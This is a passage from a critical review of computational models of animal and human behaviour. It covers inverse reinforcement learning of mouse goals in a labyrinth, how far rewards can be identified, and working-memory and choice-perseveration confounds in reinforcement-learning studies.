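| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | The previous goal | 200 trips with a port, 207 without | Thirsty and tired; exploring and tired |
| SWIRL | The previous goal and the mouse's location | 238 sequences of 500 steps, with a port | Water, home and explore |
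| PRISM | A network with a memory of earlier places and moves | 238 sequences of 500 steps, with a port | Water, home and explore |

On the 238 sequences, the held-out log-likelihood per step was −0.65 for PRISM, −0.73 for SWIRL and −0.87 for a version of PRISM with one goal. If these are natural logarithms, the models typically assigned probabilities of 52%, 48% and 42% to the mouse's actual move.

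### Does better prediction show that goals switch?

Zhu and colleagues conclude from their comparison with dynamic inverse reinforcement learning that a mouse's goals change in steps rather than smoothly. But the two methods also differ in how they work out the rewards. Theirs solves a set of linear equations exactly, whereas the older one approximates. In a simulation, their method predicted moves better even when both methods had only one goal and couldn't switch, and they credit the exact solution. Part of their method's advantage on real mice may come from this too.

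The older method also has to use one set of weights for all trips. Suppose every mouse changes goal abruptly, one after three seconds and another after nine. Shared weights can describe only the average, which changes gradually. Zhu and colleagues found that making the weights less smooth hardly helped, and they take this as evidence that the method cannot capture abrupt changes. But less smoothness wouldn't help if the problem is that the goal changes at different times on different trips. A model that gave each trip its own smooth weights would be a fairer comparison.

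The comparison between PRISM and SWIRL has a different problem. In the labyrinth, PRISM's network receives the mouse's location and move at each step, then weights the goals for that same step. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one goal that gives left turns a probability of 0.9 and another that does the same for right turns. The network already has the move, so it can always pick the matching goal, and the model appears to predict every turn with a probability of 0.9. If the held-out score uses these weights, it partly measures how well the model explains moves it has already received. SWIRL's score instead averages over the goals the mouse might have, given its earlier moves. The gap of 0.08 is therefore weak evidence about how mice change goals.

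The number of goals is partly a matter of taste. Sheng and colleagues chose three, partly to allow comparison with SWIRL. They describe the gains as leveling off from four, but their score keeps rising, from −0.65 with three goals to −0.59 with four and −0.52 with six. The gain from three goals to six is larger than PRISM's lead over SWIRL. Ke and colleagues found that prediction leveled off at four goals, but the fourth only divided exploration in two, so they present three for simplicity. Sheng and colleagues argue that goals beyond the true number break the sequence into pieces that nobody can name. That is a sensible reason to prefer a readable description, but it counts being easy to name as part of the evidence that a goal exists.

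The names of the goals also imply more than the fits show. Under the goal that Zhu and colleagues call "tired", the mouse heads for the entrance and stays there. This goal takes over within a short trip, and nobody measured fatigue. In the same work, Zhu and colleagues fitted the choices of nine thirsty mice between two spouts, one of which gave water until the rewarded side changed. Two or three goals were reasonable by the Bayesian information criterion, and they chose three because three made more biological sense. Under the first, the mice repeated wins and switched after losses. Under the second, they repeated wins but chose at random after a loss. Under the third, they tended to switch whatever happened. All of these mice may have wanted water throughout, because the model can only describe changes of strategy as changes of reward.

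Thirst and memory can also make a mouse in the labyrinth appear to switch goals. Suppose a mouse always wants water and rests at home while the port is empty. At a junction between the two, it heads for the port 95% of the time when the port is ready and for home 95% of the time when it is not, and the two conditions are equally common. An analyst who records only the mouse's location sees it go both ways from the same place. A model with one fixed reward can at best give each direction a probability of 50%, for a log-likelihood of −0.69 per choice. A model with a "water" goal and a "home" goal, given which one applies at each choice, reaches −0.20. The second model predicts far better even though the mouse's desires never changed.

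Ke and colleagues recognize that the 90-second rule makes the value of the port depend on the past, and this is one reason they include history terms. Their best fits used the last four places, the longest history they tried, but four places cover only a few moves, not 90 seconds. A direct test would combine each location with whether the port was ready, turning 127 places into 254 states. If one fixed reward over those 254 states predicted new sequences as well as three goals over 127 places, we would not need to suppose that the goals had changed. The mouse's sense of 90 seconds is surely inexact, so the test would need to allow for timing errors.

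All four methods' results about thirst also come from the same ten mice. The tests hold out trips or sequences rather than animals, so good prediction shows only that a model generalizes to other behavior from the same mice. Ke and colleagues assume that these mice acted optimally, since the mice learned the route to the port within the first hour. If that hour stays in the data, the inferred goals will partly reflect the mice's learning.

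Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, come from the group that developed SWIRL but reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Zhu and colleagues. They argue that behavior is better described as a changing blend of reusable components than as jumps between states. Their evidence for this comes from recordings of body posture. Their labyrinth analysis started from an existing division into water seeking, home seeking and exploration, so it cannot test whether that division is right. They treated the rewards inferred from it as "effective ground truth", but these correlated at only about 0.4 with the reward maps they drew up to match the three names. Those maps had a reward only at the port for water seeking, only at home for home seeking, and a small uniform reward for exploration.

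### A model that predicts better can recover a goal worse

In simulations, where the true rewards are known, methods that predicted behavior better did not always infer rewards more accurately. Zhu and colleagues simulated an animal that set out for a destination and sometimes gave up and returned to its starting point. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted its moves better than the older dynamic inverse reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues then tested the inferred rewards by calculating how far the behavior they imply falls short under the true rewards, where 0 means no shortfall. For the goal of reaching the destination, the error was 5.58 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning and 2.97 for dynamic inverse reinforcement learning at its best setting. For the goal of giving up, dynamic inverse reinforcement learning did badly.

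Sheng and colleagues found something similar with their simulated animal that grew frustrated at barriers. For the goal of reaching the destination, a model with a single fixed reward had an error of 2.06, against 2.40 for PRISM, although they write that PRISM had the lowest error for both goals. PRISM's error was lower for the goal of giving up, but only by about a sixth (5.60 against 6.74). The animal did switch between two goals, yet a model of the right general kind still recovered one of them poorly. Held-out log-likelihood averages over all moves, so a model can score well by describing common behavior and still be wrong about what the animal wants when it does something rarer.

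### Rewards that behavior cannot tell apart

Even a perfect description of a mouse's policy at every moment is consistent with many possible rewards. As Ashwood and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to the reward of every place does not change the policy, and the amount can differ from one second to the next. If a mouse came to like the whole maze more over time, its behavior would not change. The claim that home becomes more rewarding during a trip therefore means only that it becomes more rewarding relative to other places at the same moment.

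The maps have a further ambiguity. Scaling a map up and its weights down by the same factor leaves the reward unchanged, and Ashwood and colleagues adjust their estimates for this. Mixing the maps can also leave the reward unchanged. Suppose the port is worth 0.8 and home 0.2. That could be a water map with weight 0.8 and a home map with weight 0.2, or a "water plus home" map with weight 0.5 and a "water minus home" map with weight 0.3. The penalties in the fit don't favor the first description, because they treat all maps alike and a suitably scaled mixture incurs the same penalty. The total reward at each place is therefore more certain than its division into the goals that researchers name.

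Rewards for places alone are still fairly constrained. Zhu and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues instead give each action in each place its own reward, which leaves much more freedom. Pick any number φ for each place, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward − φ(s) + γ · φ(s′)

After discounting, the mouse loses on leaving a place what it gained on entering it, so the policy stays the same. For example, suppose that γ is 0.9 and the mouse gets a reward of 0.1 for each step it stays at the port and 0 for everything else. Setting φ to 1 at the port and 0 elsewhere changes the rewards to 0.9 for arriving at the port, 0 for staying and −1 for leaving. A mouse with the original rewards enjoys being at the port, while one with the new rewards enjoys getting there and dislikes leaving. They behave identically, so no amount of data on their movements would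 distinguish them.

With 127 places and four actions, each goal has 508 rewards. A policy fixes only 381 numbers, three probabilities per place, since the fourth follows from the others. The remaining 127 numbers per goal come from the method, not the mouse. If a method attaches rewards only to places, and the mouse can stay put anywhere, the only freedom left is to add one constant to every reward, because any other change that preserved the policy would give staying and moving different rewards at the same place. But a mouse may also value an action, such as leaving an empty port, and rewards attached only to places can't represent that.

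A model that assigns rewards to actions can describe any habit as a goal. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the mouse takes it, then in the formula for V above, every place has a long-run value of 0, and the softmax returns exactly the original probabilities. For example, if a mouse turns left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time out of habit, the model can reproduce this with a reward of −0.36 for turning left and −1.20 for turning right. So a good fit doesn't show that the mouse was pursuing a goal.

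Assumptions about how goals change over time also narrow the possibilities. If goals could change freely at every step, four goals, one for each action, would explain any path. Assuming that switches are rare prevents this. Suppose one goal gives a turn a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and the mouse keeps its current goal with a probability of 0.95 at each step. Switching to the other goal and back lowers the log-likelihood by 5.9, and each move that the other goal explains better raises it by 2.2. The fit will therefore include a brief change of goal only if it lasts at least three moves. If the probability of keeping a goal were 0.8, two moves would be enough. SWIRL and hierarchical inverse Q-learning estimate such probabilities from the data. PRISM instead penalizes rapid change, with penalties that Sheng and colleagues set to 2.22 and 1.48 for the labyrinth and to 0 in their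 other experiments.

It is reasonable to assume that a thirsty mouse rarely switches goals, and this assumption makes it easier to tell when its behavior changed. It doesn't help identify what the mouse wanted before and after the change, because φ can be chosen freely and separately for each goal.

### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

Measurements from the brain could help choose among rewards that fit behavior equally well. Dopamine is a natural candidate because the neurons that release it respond to rewards and to signs that a reward is coming. The available comparisons use different recordings, which Markowitz and colleagues published in 2023. The researchers filmed mice wandering around an empty arena with no explicit rewards while measuring dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. A computer program divided the film into short movements such as grooming, sniffing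 and running. In the models, the current movement is the situation and the next movement is the action.

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) analyzed 159 such sequences. Their method infers a distribution of rewards for each transition between movements, because dopamine varies even when a mouse repeats the same transition. The average inferred reward correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, better than with a single fixed reward for each transition. Ke and colleagues had fitted SWIRL with five goals to the same recordings, and their correlations for the separate goals were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27, an average of 0.27.

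A correlation of 0.3 means that the inferred reward accounts for about 9% of the variation in dopamine. The fit used only behavior, so even a modest correlation is interesting. Wu and colleagues also report that the inferred distributions have a similar shape to the distribution of dopamine. This match is less independent of the dopamine data, because they chose a skewed family of distributions based on the skew of dopamine signals. They claim only to recover a reward that is compatible with the behavior under their assumptions, not the true reward.

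The correlation also has a simpler explanation than desire. When rewards are assigned to transitions, a transition's inferred reward can be little more than the logarithm of how often the mouse makes it, as with the habitual left-turner. Markowitz and colleagues had found that a simulated learner rewarded with the recorded dopamine reproduced the mice's transitions, so common transitions probably come with more dopamine. If raw transition frequencies also correlated with dopamine at 0.3, the inferred rewards would explain dopamine no better than the frequencies do.

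The reward in Wu and colleagues' work stays the same over time, so their work doesn't address changing goals. Ke and colleagues do model changing goals, and they compare each goal's rewards with the average dopamine level while the mouse was pursuing that goal. A more direct test would be to check whether dopamine shifts at the moments when, according to the model, the mouse switches goals.

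## Memory experiments: working memory against gradual reward learning

In the labyrinth, a mouse's memory of when it last drank could be mistaken for a change of goal. Memory causes a similar problem in human learning experiments. Someone who presses a key, sees that it was correct and presses it again a few seconds later may just remember the answer. Working memory is the small amount of information that people actively hold in mind for a short time. It can store an answer after a single trial, so a learner model without it will tend to fit this fast learning with a high learning rate.

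### The set-size task

To separate memory from gradual learning, Collins and Frank (2012), in *How much of reinforcement learning is working memory, not reinforcement learning?*, varied how many pictures people had to learn at once. Participants saw one picture at a time, such as a cat or an elephant, and pressed one of three keys. Each picture had one correct key, and participants got truthful feedback after every press. Each block used two to six new pictures, a number called the set size, and showed each picture 10 to 15 times. The pictures came in mixed order, so a given picture returned after about two trials on average in a set of two and about six in a set of six.

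The set size should make no difference to a gradual reward learner, because it learns a separate value for each combination of picture and key, and trials with the elephant leave the values for the cat unchanged. A person who holds the answers in mind can hold only a limited number, and forgets some while other pictures are on the screen.

People learn small sets of stimuli almost perfectly within a few presentations and large sets much more slowly. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (2025) found that accuracy rose faster with each presentation in smaller sets (p = 0.0016), and attributes the difference to memory rather than to faster reward learning. *Adolescent and adult mice use both incremental reinforcement learning and short term memory* found that set size mattered much less in mice that learned which action went with each odor.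 Males did somewhat better with two odors than with four, but probably because the same odor came up twice in a row more often when there were only two.

### A mixture of memory and gradual learning

The standard model of the task runs two learners in parallel. The version below comes from *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025). Both learners start with a value of 1/3 for each key, because one of the three keys is correct.

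The memory learner stores a value W for each picture and key. After a press, W for that picture and key becomes the outcome, 1 or 0, which amounts to a learning rate of 1. On every later trial, W slips back toward its starting point:

W ← W + φ(1/3 − W)

The decay φ is the fraction of the remaining information that the person loses per trial. The gradual learner is the familiar Q ← Q + α(r − Q), with a small learning rate α and no decay. The model puts each set of values through a softmax and mixes the results:

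P(key) = w · P_memory(key) + (1 − w) · P_gradual(key), where w = ρ · min(1, K/n)

K is the number of pictures the person can hold in mind, n is the set size, and ρ is the person's overall reliance on memory. When n is no larger than K, memory has its full weight, ρ. For larger sets, the weight falls in proportion to K/n. The model also includes a rate of random lapses, and Collins fixes the inverse temperature β at 25.

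Suppose K = 3, ρ = 0.9, φ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, with no lapses. The first time a picture appears, the person can only guess, and is right one time in three. The table gives the chance of a correct press the second time it appears, after the average delay for each set size.

| | Gradual learning alone, any set size | Both learners, 2 pictures | Both learners, 6 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on memory | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
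| Correct if the first guess was right | 53% | 95% | 74% |
| Correct if the first guess was wrong | 38% | 49% | 43% |
| Correct overall | 43% | 64% | 54% |

Even a perfect memory would reach only 67% overall, because after a wrong guess two keys are still possible. With these settings, almost all of the difference between the set sizes comes from the weight on memory. Forgetting contributes little, because after five intervening trials the stored answer is still clear enough to produce the right choice. Forgetting would matter more for someone with a decay of 0.37. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* estimated that value as the average for people with schizophrenia, compared with 0.10 for healthy adults.

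### What happens when the model leaves memory out

In the same example, an analyst whose model left out memory would overestimate the learning rate. Gradual learning alone would need a rate of about 0.27 to reach 64% on the second presentation, and about 0.11 to reach 54% in the set of six. The true rate is 0.05 in both cases, so the first estimate is more than five times the true rate and the second is more than twice it. The learning rate would also seem to depend on the number of pictures, although only the usefulness of memory has changed.

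The same error can affect comparisons between people. *Age-related differences in prefrontal glutamate are associated with increased working memory decay* describes older adults whose faster forgetting looks like a learning deficit. In *Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems*, Senta, Bishop and Collins (2025) fitted models with and without memory to the same choices by 164 students in an online version of the task. In their best model with memory, students with more physical symptoms of anxiety had a lower learning rate and faster memory decay. Both correlations were about 0.22 in size, or 5% of the variance. Only two of the ten models without memory showed a lower learning rate, and in eight or nine (the paper gives both figures), part of the anxious students' poorer performance was fitted as random choice noise.

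Comparisons between models with and without memory also depend on the rest of the model. Senta and colleagues' simplest memory model fitted 2,141 points worse on the Akaike criterion than their best model without memory. Adding the assumption that people partly ignore negative feedback improved the memory model by 2,401 points. In the best-fitting version, the gradual learner learned nothing from errors. A reward learner should use errors to avoid repeating them, so it is unclear what the gradual learner learns.

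### Retention tests

During learning, working memory and gradual reward learning usually favor the same key, so it is hard to tell which produced a correct press. A later test without feedback can help, because working memory fades long before it. In *The Tortoise and the Hare*, Collins (2018) taught 85 students which key to press for pictures in sets of three and six. After an unrelated task of about 11 minutes, the students took a surprise test on 54 of the pictures.

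Students had learned the sets of three more accurately, but at the test they did better on pictures from sets of six (p = 0.0003). Of the 85 students, 58 showed this advantage, and the overall result held in each of two separate samples. The advantage was larger among pictures that a student had answered correctly on the last six presentations, so it was not due to differences in how well students knew the pictures by the end of learning.

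If memory and gradual learning were independent, the pictures learned more accurately should also have been retained better. Collins therefore proposed that memory interferes with the gradual learner. The prediction error becomes the gap between the reward and a blend of both expectations:

δ = r − (w · W + (1 − w) · Q)

With the earlier settings, someone who has pressed the right key once and still remembers it clearly has W = 1 and Q = 0.37. In a set of three, memory has a weight of 0.9, so the person expects a reward of 0.94 and a second win gives a prediction error of only 0.06. In a set of six, the weight is 0.45 and the prediction error is 0.35, more than five times as large. The same win therefore raises Q much more when memory is overloaded. A model in which the gradual learner's prediction error depends on this blended expectation predicted choices better than one with independent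 learners. A model in which memory lowers the learning rate fitted equally well, but Collins preferred blended expectations because of brain recordings.

The choices alone don't show that reward learning was responsible. Pictures in a set of six also return after longer gaps, and people generally remember material better when practice is spaced. Collins acknowledges that long-term memory probably contributes to test performance. The effect was also weaker in Senta and colleagues' experiment, where test accuracy averaged 65% and showed no significant trend with set size (p = 0.33). Accuracy still dropped less from learning to test for larger sets, but this must happen if people learn larger sets less accurately and then do equally well on all sets at test.

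### Habit and memory without reward learning

Collins made a much stronger claim in 2025, that people's choices in this task show no sign of gradual reward learning. The evidence comes from errors in seven data sets with 594 participants, including children and people with schizophrenia.

Each picture has two wrong keys. If people learn from the feedback after pressing one, their later errors on that picture should more often be the other. People showed this pattern when the set of pictures was small. Five data sets included sets of six pictures, and four of those five showed no detectable avoidance of past errors. Late in learning, in two data sets, people who made errors in large sets pressed the wrong key they had pressed more often before.

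Models with memory and gradual reward learning couldn't reproduce this pattern, even when the gradual learner ignored errors completely, because memory still has some influence in a set of six and makes people less likely to repeat past errors. Suppose someone with the earlier settings presses a wrong key on the first presentation and makes another error on the second. If the person learned nothing from the first error, the second should repeat it 50% of the time.

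| What the slow process does after an error | Share of second errors that repeat the first |
|---|---|
| Lowers the value of the key, as in standard reward learning | 24% |
| Nothing | 31% |
| Strengthens the key, as after a reward | 46% |

Only a slow process that strengthens wrong choices can cancel the influence of memory. Collins therefore replaced the gradual reward learner with a habit learner. It ignores outcomes, like the choice kernel, but keeps a separate strength H for each picture and key, which every press of that key updates:

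H ← H + α(1 − H)

The model separately includes a general tendency to repeat the last key. In the best version, errors could strengthen a habit less than correct presses. This model fitted better than the models with reward learning in all six data sets from the standard task, and it reproduced the pattern of errors. When Collins let the subjective outcome of an error vary between 0 and 1, the fitted value was near 1 for most participants.

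In simulations of a two-option bandit, a habit learner alone performed at chance. When a simple memory guided half of the choices, the memory picked the better option more often, and the habit learner copied those choices until its policy resembled that of a reward learner. Earlier analyses could therefore have mistaken such a habit for a learned value.

The evidence is strong against the mixture of memory and gradual reward learning that researchers had been using, but weaker for habit, because other processes could also make people repeat an error. Someone may misremember a wrong key as the right one, or confuse two pictures and keep pressing the key that is correct for the other. Collins tested whether people preferred one key throughout and found that this didn't explain the pattern, but the test doesn't rule out mistaken beliefs about individual pictures.

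The claim that reward learning is absent also depends on what counts as reward learning. In a version of the task with 34 participants, correct keys earned positive feedback on only 92% or 77% of trials, so a single outcome could mislead. A model combining memory and habit again fitted best, but here Collins let the memory learner average outcomes over several trials, with an update much like the gradual learner's, plus forgetting. The model therefore still includes a value learned from reward, which Collins classifies as memory because it fades quickly and has more influence in small sets.

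### The case for keeping gradual reward learning

Collins does not rule out a third, reward-based process. A model with memory, habit and reward learning reproduced the errors but fitted worse than the model without reward learning. Collins suggests that reward learning may be present in the brain but contribute little to behavior in such tasks, or may be easier to detect in other experiments.

*Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, published ten months later, keeps gradual reward learning in its model alongside working memory. With the learning rate set to 0, the model's simulated choices and reaction times no longer matched those of real participants. This shows that the model needs some slow process, but the comparison didn't test whether a habit could replace reward learning.

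Its retention test, which the model predicted accurately, is more relevant. Participants chose which of two pictures had been rewarded more often. A habit of pressing a certain key for the cat gives no direct reason to prefer the cat to the elephant, so this result is evidence that participants kept some record of reward. It isn't decisive, because the key that someone presses consistently in this task is usually the correct one, and participants could have made the same choices by sensing how firmly each picture was tied to a key.

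The 2018 retention result, that students retained larger sets better, is also a problem for the habit account. The habit rule does not slow habit formation when memory is working well. It should therefore produce equal retention for pictures on which people made the same choices equally often, and better retention for small sets, in which they made more correct choices. A habit account could explain the result if choices guided by memory strengthened habits less, but the 2025 model has no such interaction.

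Studies of other tasks also suggest that memory does more than the basic learner model assumes (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026, *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*; *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*).

### What a fitted value means under each account

If gradual reward learning is real, its learned value reflects past rewards, but the amount learned also depends on how working memory contributed at the time. Under the interaction that Collins proposed in 2018, the same two wins produce a higher learned value in a set of six than in a set of three. An analyst who took learned value as a measure of desire would conclude that people care more about being right when the task is harder. To avoid this error, the analyst would have to fit the memory process too and correct for its effect.

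If the slow process is a habit, the fitted value mainly reflects what the person has done. If someone presses the same wrong key for a picture five times, with α = 0.05 and errors counting as much as correct presses, the habit rises from 0.33 to 0.48, while a reward learner's value would fall to 0.26. Reading the habit as a learned value would then wrongly suggest that the person expected a reward from a key that had never been rewarded. Information about what the person wants would instead be in the memory process, and the best evidence of it would be how choices change right after an outcome, before the memory fades.

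Under either account, this task is not a good measure of how much people want a reward. In one data set, 30 participants earned points for correct answers in half of the blocks and avoided losing points in the other half. Collins found no difference in behavior between the two kinds of block, and letting the model's parameters differ between them did not improve the fit. The sample was small enough that a small difference could have been missed, but the result suggests that participants used the feedback mostly to find out which key was right.

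## Choice repetition and history effects mistaken for learning from reward

The habit learner in Collins's memory experiments strengthens a key press whether or not the answer was right. Researchers who use bandit tasks often add a similar process, called a choice trace, to models that also learn values from reward. An option's trace grows each time the subject picks it, whatever the outcome. If a model leaves the trace out, a person who tends to repeat choices can appear to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones.

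### A choice trace beside the learned value

The choice trace C follows the same formula as the choice kernel. After each choice, it moves a fraction τ of the way toward 1 for the chosen option and toward 0 for the other. The rate τ determines how many past choices matter. At τ = 1 only the last choice counts, while at τ = 0.1 a choice made ten trials ago still has some influence. The softmax then uses both records:

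P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β(Q_A − Q_B) + φ(C_A − C_B)

The quantity x is the log-odds of choosing A, so x = 0 means an even chance. The parameter φ is the strength of perseveration. A learner tends to repeat recent choices when φ is positive and to avoid them when it is negative.

### How repetition turns into a learning bias

Many bandit studies model the learner with two learning rates instead of a trace, α+ for outcomes better than expected and α− for outcomes worse than expected. In people, the fitted α+ is often higher than α−, which researchers call a positivity bias. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, also studied tasks that show participants what the other option would have paid. These participants seemed to learn more from outcomes that supported their choice, meaning wins on the option they picked and losses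 on the one they rejected.

Suppose a learner has the same learning rate after wins and losses, α = 0.3, with β = 3, and also has a choice trace with τ = 0.4 and φ = 1.5. A win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and all values and traces start at 0. After the learner picks A once, a win raises the log-odds of picking A again by 0.9 and a loss lowers them by 0.9, while the trace adds 0.6 in both cases. The log-odds are therefore 1.5 after a win and −0.3 after a loss.

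A model with two learning rates and no trace can produce both numbers only through learning. With β = 3, it matches them exactly at α+ = 0.5 and α− = 0.1, so the learner appears to learn five times as much from wins as from losses. The table gives the chance of choosing A again after one or two choices of A.

| Outcomes of choosing A | True learner (one learning rate and a trace) | Two learning rates, no trace |
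|---|---|---|
| Win | 82% | 82% |
| Loss | 43% | 43% |
| Win, then win | 92% | 90% |
| Win, then loss | 67% | 74% |
| Loss, then win | 77% | 79% |
| Loss, then loss | 36% | 36% |

The two models' predictions differ noticeably only for choices that follow a win and then a loss. It would take more than 200 of these choices alone to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the true model.

The mistake also makes the learner seem over-optimistic. If A wins half the time, it is worth 0 on average, and a learner with one learning rate who keeps choosing it will value it at 0 on average. The model with two learning rates puts that average at 0.67, as if the learner expected A to win 83% of the time. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, argue that people's learning bias generates over-optimistic expectations of reward,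 but in this example the optimism comes entirely from fitting two learning rates to a learner who has one.

Katahira described this artifact in 2018, and Sugawara and Katahira (2021) reproduced it in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*. They simulated learners with a single learning rate of 0.5 and a choice trace (φ = 1.5). When they fitted a model with two learning rates, it showed a clear positivity bias. Conversely, when the simulated learners had α+ = 0.5, α− = 0.2 and no trace, a model with one learning rate and a trace wrongly found perseveration. A hybrid model with two learning rates and a trace recovered the true pattern in both cases.

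### Does the bias survive in human data?

Sugawara and Katahira then tested 143 people online. Each person did 192 trials with feedback on only the chosen option and 192 with feedback on both options. Fits of the model without a trace showed a positivity bias in the first task and a confirmation bias in the second. Neither bias was significant in the hybrid model (p = 0.59 and p = 0.36).

The length of the trace mattered. The 2017 study had rejected perseveration, but its model counted only the most recent choice. When Sugawara and Katahira used such a short trace, the biases shrank but remained significant. They also reanalyzed the 2017 data, with 20 people in each task, and the gradual trace removed the positivity bias there too (p = 0.88). A weak confirmation bias remained (p = 0.03). In an older data set from Niv and colleagues, 16 people had seemed to learn more from bad news than from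 good, and that bias remained with the trace in the model.

Palminteri responded with *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), a larger reanalysis of nine experiments with 363 people and 126,192 trials, including data from critics of the bias. Adding a gradual trace of past choices to the model significantly reduced the estimated confirmation bias, but the bias remained significant in most experiments and in the pooled data. Palminteri concluded that it is a robust feature of human learning.

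Both sides relied on the hybrid model to separate the two processes. In the preprint *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) show that fitting this model can produce a false bias. They fitted a learner with one learning rate and a trace to each participant in ten experiments from the same four papers. They then simulated 1,001 data sets from each fit and fitted the hybrid model to them. The hybrid fits showed a confirmation bias in nearly all the experiments, although no simulated learner had one.

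The false bias came partly from the earlier studies' use of a prior that favored values of φ near 0. With this prior, the fits underestimated perseveration, and the leftover repetition was attributed to unequal learning rates. Fitting without priors reduced the false bias but didn't remove it. In one common task design, the bias disappeared only after about 7,000 trials without priors, and it would take about 100,000 with them. Vidal-Perez and colleagues note that these experiments usually have 200 to 400 trials.

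They therefore proposed testing whether the bias in the real data exceeds the false bias that the simulations produce. The table compares this test with the usual method, which is to fit the hybrid model with priors and test whether the bias differs from 0.

| Measure of bias | Experiments with a significant bias, usual method | Experiments with a significant bias, new test |
|---|---|---|
| α+ − α− | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
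| (α+ − α−) / (α+ + α−) | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Only three experiments passed the new test on both measures, and neither of Sugawara and Katahira's two tasks passed on either. Across all ten experiments, though, the bias was larger than the simulations could explain (p < 0.001), with a pooled difference between the learning rates of only about 0.1. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025) treat both processes as established in people and ask whether either is useful to a learner. Some bias probably remains on average, but it is much smaller than estimates from a model without a trace, and single experiments often can't detect it reliably.

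The new test rules out a learner with one constant learning rate and this kind of trace, but other kinds of unbiased learner could pass it. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, simulated a learner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of evidence. If the learner starts with no idea how often an option wins, this amounts to a learning rate of 1/3 on the first outcome, 1/4 on the second and 1/12 on the tenth. The rates are the same for wins and losses, but once the learner has settled on an option, a loss changes little, so the learner keeps choosing it. Fitting the usual model with two constant learning rates to these choices makes the learner appear to have positivity and confirmation bias.

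*Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four experiments in which the bias appeared when people chose freely but not when their choices were forced. People may favor their own decisions, but the difference could also come from leaving the choice trace out of the model, if that trace grows only after free choices.

Mistaking repetition for learning can also distort comparisons between people. Some studies report that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learn less from bad outcomes. Vidal-Perez and colleagues point out that if the patients merely repeated choices more than other people, even the hybrid model would count part of that repetition as weaker learning from losses. Social preferences can be misread in the same way. In *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task*, participants chose between avatars that could react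 positively or negatively, and the paper attributes the pursuit of hard-to-get avatars to perseverance.

### Choice history in monkeys and mice

Researchers who study animals often estimate the effect of past choices directly, by regression:

log-odds of A = Σ a_i · (reward from A − reward from B, i trials ago) + Σ b_i · (+1 if A, −1 if B, i trials ago)

The weights a_i measure how rewards from i trials ago influence the current choice, and the weights b_i measure the influence of the past choices themselves. Lau and Glimcher (2005) fitted a regression of this kind to the choices of two monkeys whose options rewarded them at changing rates. Both sets of weights were needed to reproduce the monkeys' choices from trial to trial.

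Beron and colleagues (2022) found that a short rule could describe how thirsty mice chose between two water ports whose payoffs switched. The rule combines a fading record of rewarded choices with a constant tendency to repeat the last choice, which they call stickiness. It is mathematically equivalent to a reward learner with forgetting and a tendency to repeat, and also to a mouse that infers which port is currently better but is reluctant to switch. We therefore cannot tell from the choices alone whether a mouse stores a value for each port or a belief about which one is better. The mice earned nearly as much water as possible, so stickiness lost them little water.

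A trace can also be indistinguishable from a difference in what the animal values. This happens when the values of unchosen options fade toward 0 and learned values and choice traces change at the same rate. With β = 3 and φ = 2, an animal that has a trace and counts a win as 1 and a miss as 0 makes exactly the same choices as one that has no trace and counts a win as 1.67 and a miss as 0.67. As with the negative baselines in mice trained from scratch, an analyst could mistake the habit for a liking for misses. The two accounts can be told apart only if the trace and the learned value change at different rates, for example if the trace builds up more slowly.

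### Slow drift that looks like learning

In a perceptual task such as the wheel task, the patch alone determines the right answer, so a trained animal gains nothing by using past outcomes. Past trials still influence the choices of animals and people. Lak and colleagues (2020) reported that a reward made mice, rats and humans more likely to repeat a choice if the decision had been hard. They explained this with a learning model in which a reward is less expected when the subject was unsure of its answer.

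A slow drift in the animal's side preference can produce the same pattern without any learning. Suppose a mouse leans right for hundreds of trials and then left for hundreds more. Each lean shifts the log-odds of its choice by 1 toward that side, while an easy patch shifts them by 4 toward the patch and a hard one by 0.5. The mouse gets an easy right patch correct 99% of the time when leaning right and 95% when leaning left, so a reward on that trial gives almost no information about which way it leans. It gets a hard right patch correct 82% of the time when leaning right but only 38% when leaning left, so a reward there means that the mouse is probably leaning right and will probably still be doing so on the next trial. If the next patch is invisible, the mouse turns right 59% of the time after a reward on a hard right patch and 50% after a reward on an easy one.

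Lak and colleagues proposed a correction for this problem. A slow drift links each trial equally to the trial after it and the trial before it, whereas learning can affect only later trials. They therefore measured the apparent effect of a trial on the previous choice, which cannot be real, and subtracted it from the apparent effect on the next choice.

Gupta and Brody (2022), in *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, confirmed that the correction works when drift is the only thing linking trials. It fails when the animal also has real history effects. Suppose an animal repeats its choice 70% of the time after a reward and 50% after a miss, and rewards come at random on 80% of trials. Misses don't affect the animal's next choice. But an unrewarded choice matches the choice before it 66% of the time, because most earlier trials were rewarded and the animal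 often repeats after rewards. The correction subtracts this 66% from the 50% repetition rate after misses, so the animal appears to switch after misses.

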